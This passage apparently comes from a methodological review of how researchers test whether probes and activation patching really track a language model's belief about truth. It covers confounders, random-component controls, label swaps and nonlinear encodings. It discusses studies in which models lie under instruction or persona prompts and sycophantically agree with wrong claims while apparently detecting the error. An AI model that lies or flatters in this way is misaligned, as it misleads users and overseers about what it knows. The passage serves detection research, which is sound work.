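A probe can pass several checks for confounders and still fail to track truth. Von Klinski and colleagues built a check for whether probes detect obedience rather than truth, in which the correct sum breaks a formatting rule and a wrong sum obeys it. The probe fitted on plain statements scored 0.070 on this check, and their own probe scored 1.000. But in Gemma 4 31B, Cooney's probe was almost perfect on this check and two others, then scored 0.171 on true and false answers under the same persona prompt. There must have been another confounder that nobody had listed.

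Label swaps test whether the replaced component tracks the country or its letter. If the researchers reassign the letters and the same component still promotes Japan, it tracks the country. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* compared patches that matched the options by content with patches that matched them by symbol. In one condition, replacing the whole vector in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was much less faithful than replacing only the probe's component, so a clean result from a partial patch should be interpreted with particular care.

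The researchers should also replace a random component of equal size, which should leave both the first answer and the price roughly unchanged. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* used random changes of equal length, and also replaced activations with themselves to check that the procedure alone had no effect. When patching or silencing heads, Pandey compared the chosen heads with random ones that write equally large vectors. A stricter control injects a different value of the same variable. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) did this with a model's running estimate of the hidden state behind a sequence. Injecting a target estimate moved the predictions towards it, while a random estimate produced no such shift.

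Comparing prompts that produce the same rate of lying can partly separate the effect of lying from the effect of wording. Jayabahu found 12 pairs of instructions whose lying rates differed by at most 5 percentage points. The AUROC of refitted probes still differed by a median of 0.335 within a pair, while that of a frozen probe differed by a median of 0.025 in the 10 pairs where it could be compared. The ideal control would keep the wording fixed and change the behaviour, but Jayabahu points out that this is impossible just before the answer without an intervention, because the prompt fully determines the activation there.

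Tests that vary the user's opinion also need to hold constant whether the user is right. Changing the stated country from China to Japan changes both which option the user names and whether the user is right. *What Would Falsify It?* describes the same problem in its own comparison, where changing the option in an expert's hint also changed whether the hint agreed with the answer. Comparing China with Kenya avoids this problem because the user is wrong both times.

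### Studies from 2026 that combine several tests

Sturgeon and colleagues come closest to a full set of tests on the behavioural side. They compared frozen and refitted probes, measured angles between probe directions, challenged the models and asked dependent questions. They also fitted a probe to separate false claims that a historical figure would have accepted from false claims the figure would have rejected. Its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction, so the truth readout probably wasn't just tracking the figure's opinions. Their main experiments measure activations and replies but don't replace part of an activation.

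Chen and colleagues cover much of what is missing there. They applied label swaps, the logit lens, head patching and probes to the same four-option questions, but scored the interventions on the immediate answer. *Representations in Motion* combined refitted directions, cosines and head patching, with random heads as a control, and its lying experiments used true-or-false answers.

Pandey combined probe transfer, a logit lens, patching and ablation across twelve models. Training against sycophancy reduced agreement with wrong claims by 93% in Mistral-7B and 46% in Gemma-2-2B, but probe transfer changed by at most 0.05 AUROC. A large change in behaviour can therefore leave a probe's result almost unchanged. Asking the models to use the disputed fact in a different task would be a more direct test of Pandey's claim that they agree despite detecting the error.

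### What the design still can't decide

Mixtures are the most likely complication. If 55% of prices are correct, the model may have revised its belief about half of the cities, or it may be close to undecided about all of them. Testing each city several times with different prices and wordings would help distinguish these cases. But a model can also weaken its belief, prepare a separate answer and turn the direction slightly, all on the same item. The experiment could then show that more than one thing changed, but not precisely how much each change contributed.

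The probes and replacements also assume that the model encodes these variables linearly. If it doesn't, a mixed-fit linear probe can fail even though the model still encodes the fact. In a two-answer task, a more flexible probe can infer the truth by combining the instruction with the answer the model is about to give. This shortcut is much weaker with four options, because knowing that the model will lie and say China still leaves Japan, Kenya and Brazil as possible correct answers. Even if a flexible probe finds a nonlinear encoding, researchers still need a way to replace it cleanly.

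A retained copy of the fact can make these tests misleading in two ways. A mixed-fit probe may find a copy that the model never uses. If replacing that copy didn't affect the price, this would suggest that the model doesn't use the copy at that position, but it could still be using another copy elsewhere. The model might also revise its belief for the first answer, then retrieve the original fact when asked about the price. Its prices would be correct throughout, as they would be with a separate answer, and a retained copy could make the mixed-fit probe succeed as well.

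The price question can't distinguish a revised belief from a supposition, either, since a model that is only supposing that Tokyo is in China should also quote $55. It would help to ask the model for both the real price and the price under the supposition in the same reply.
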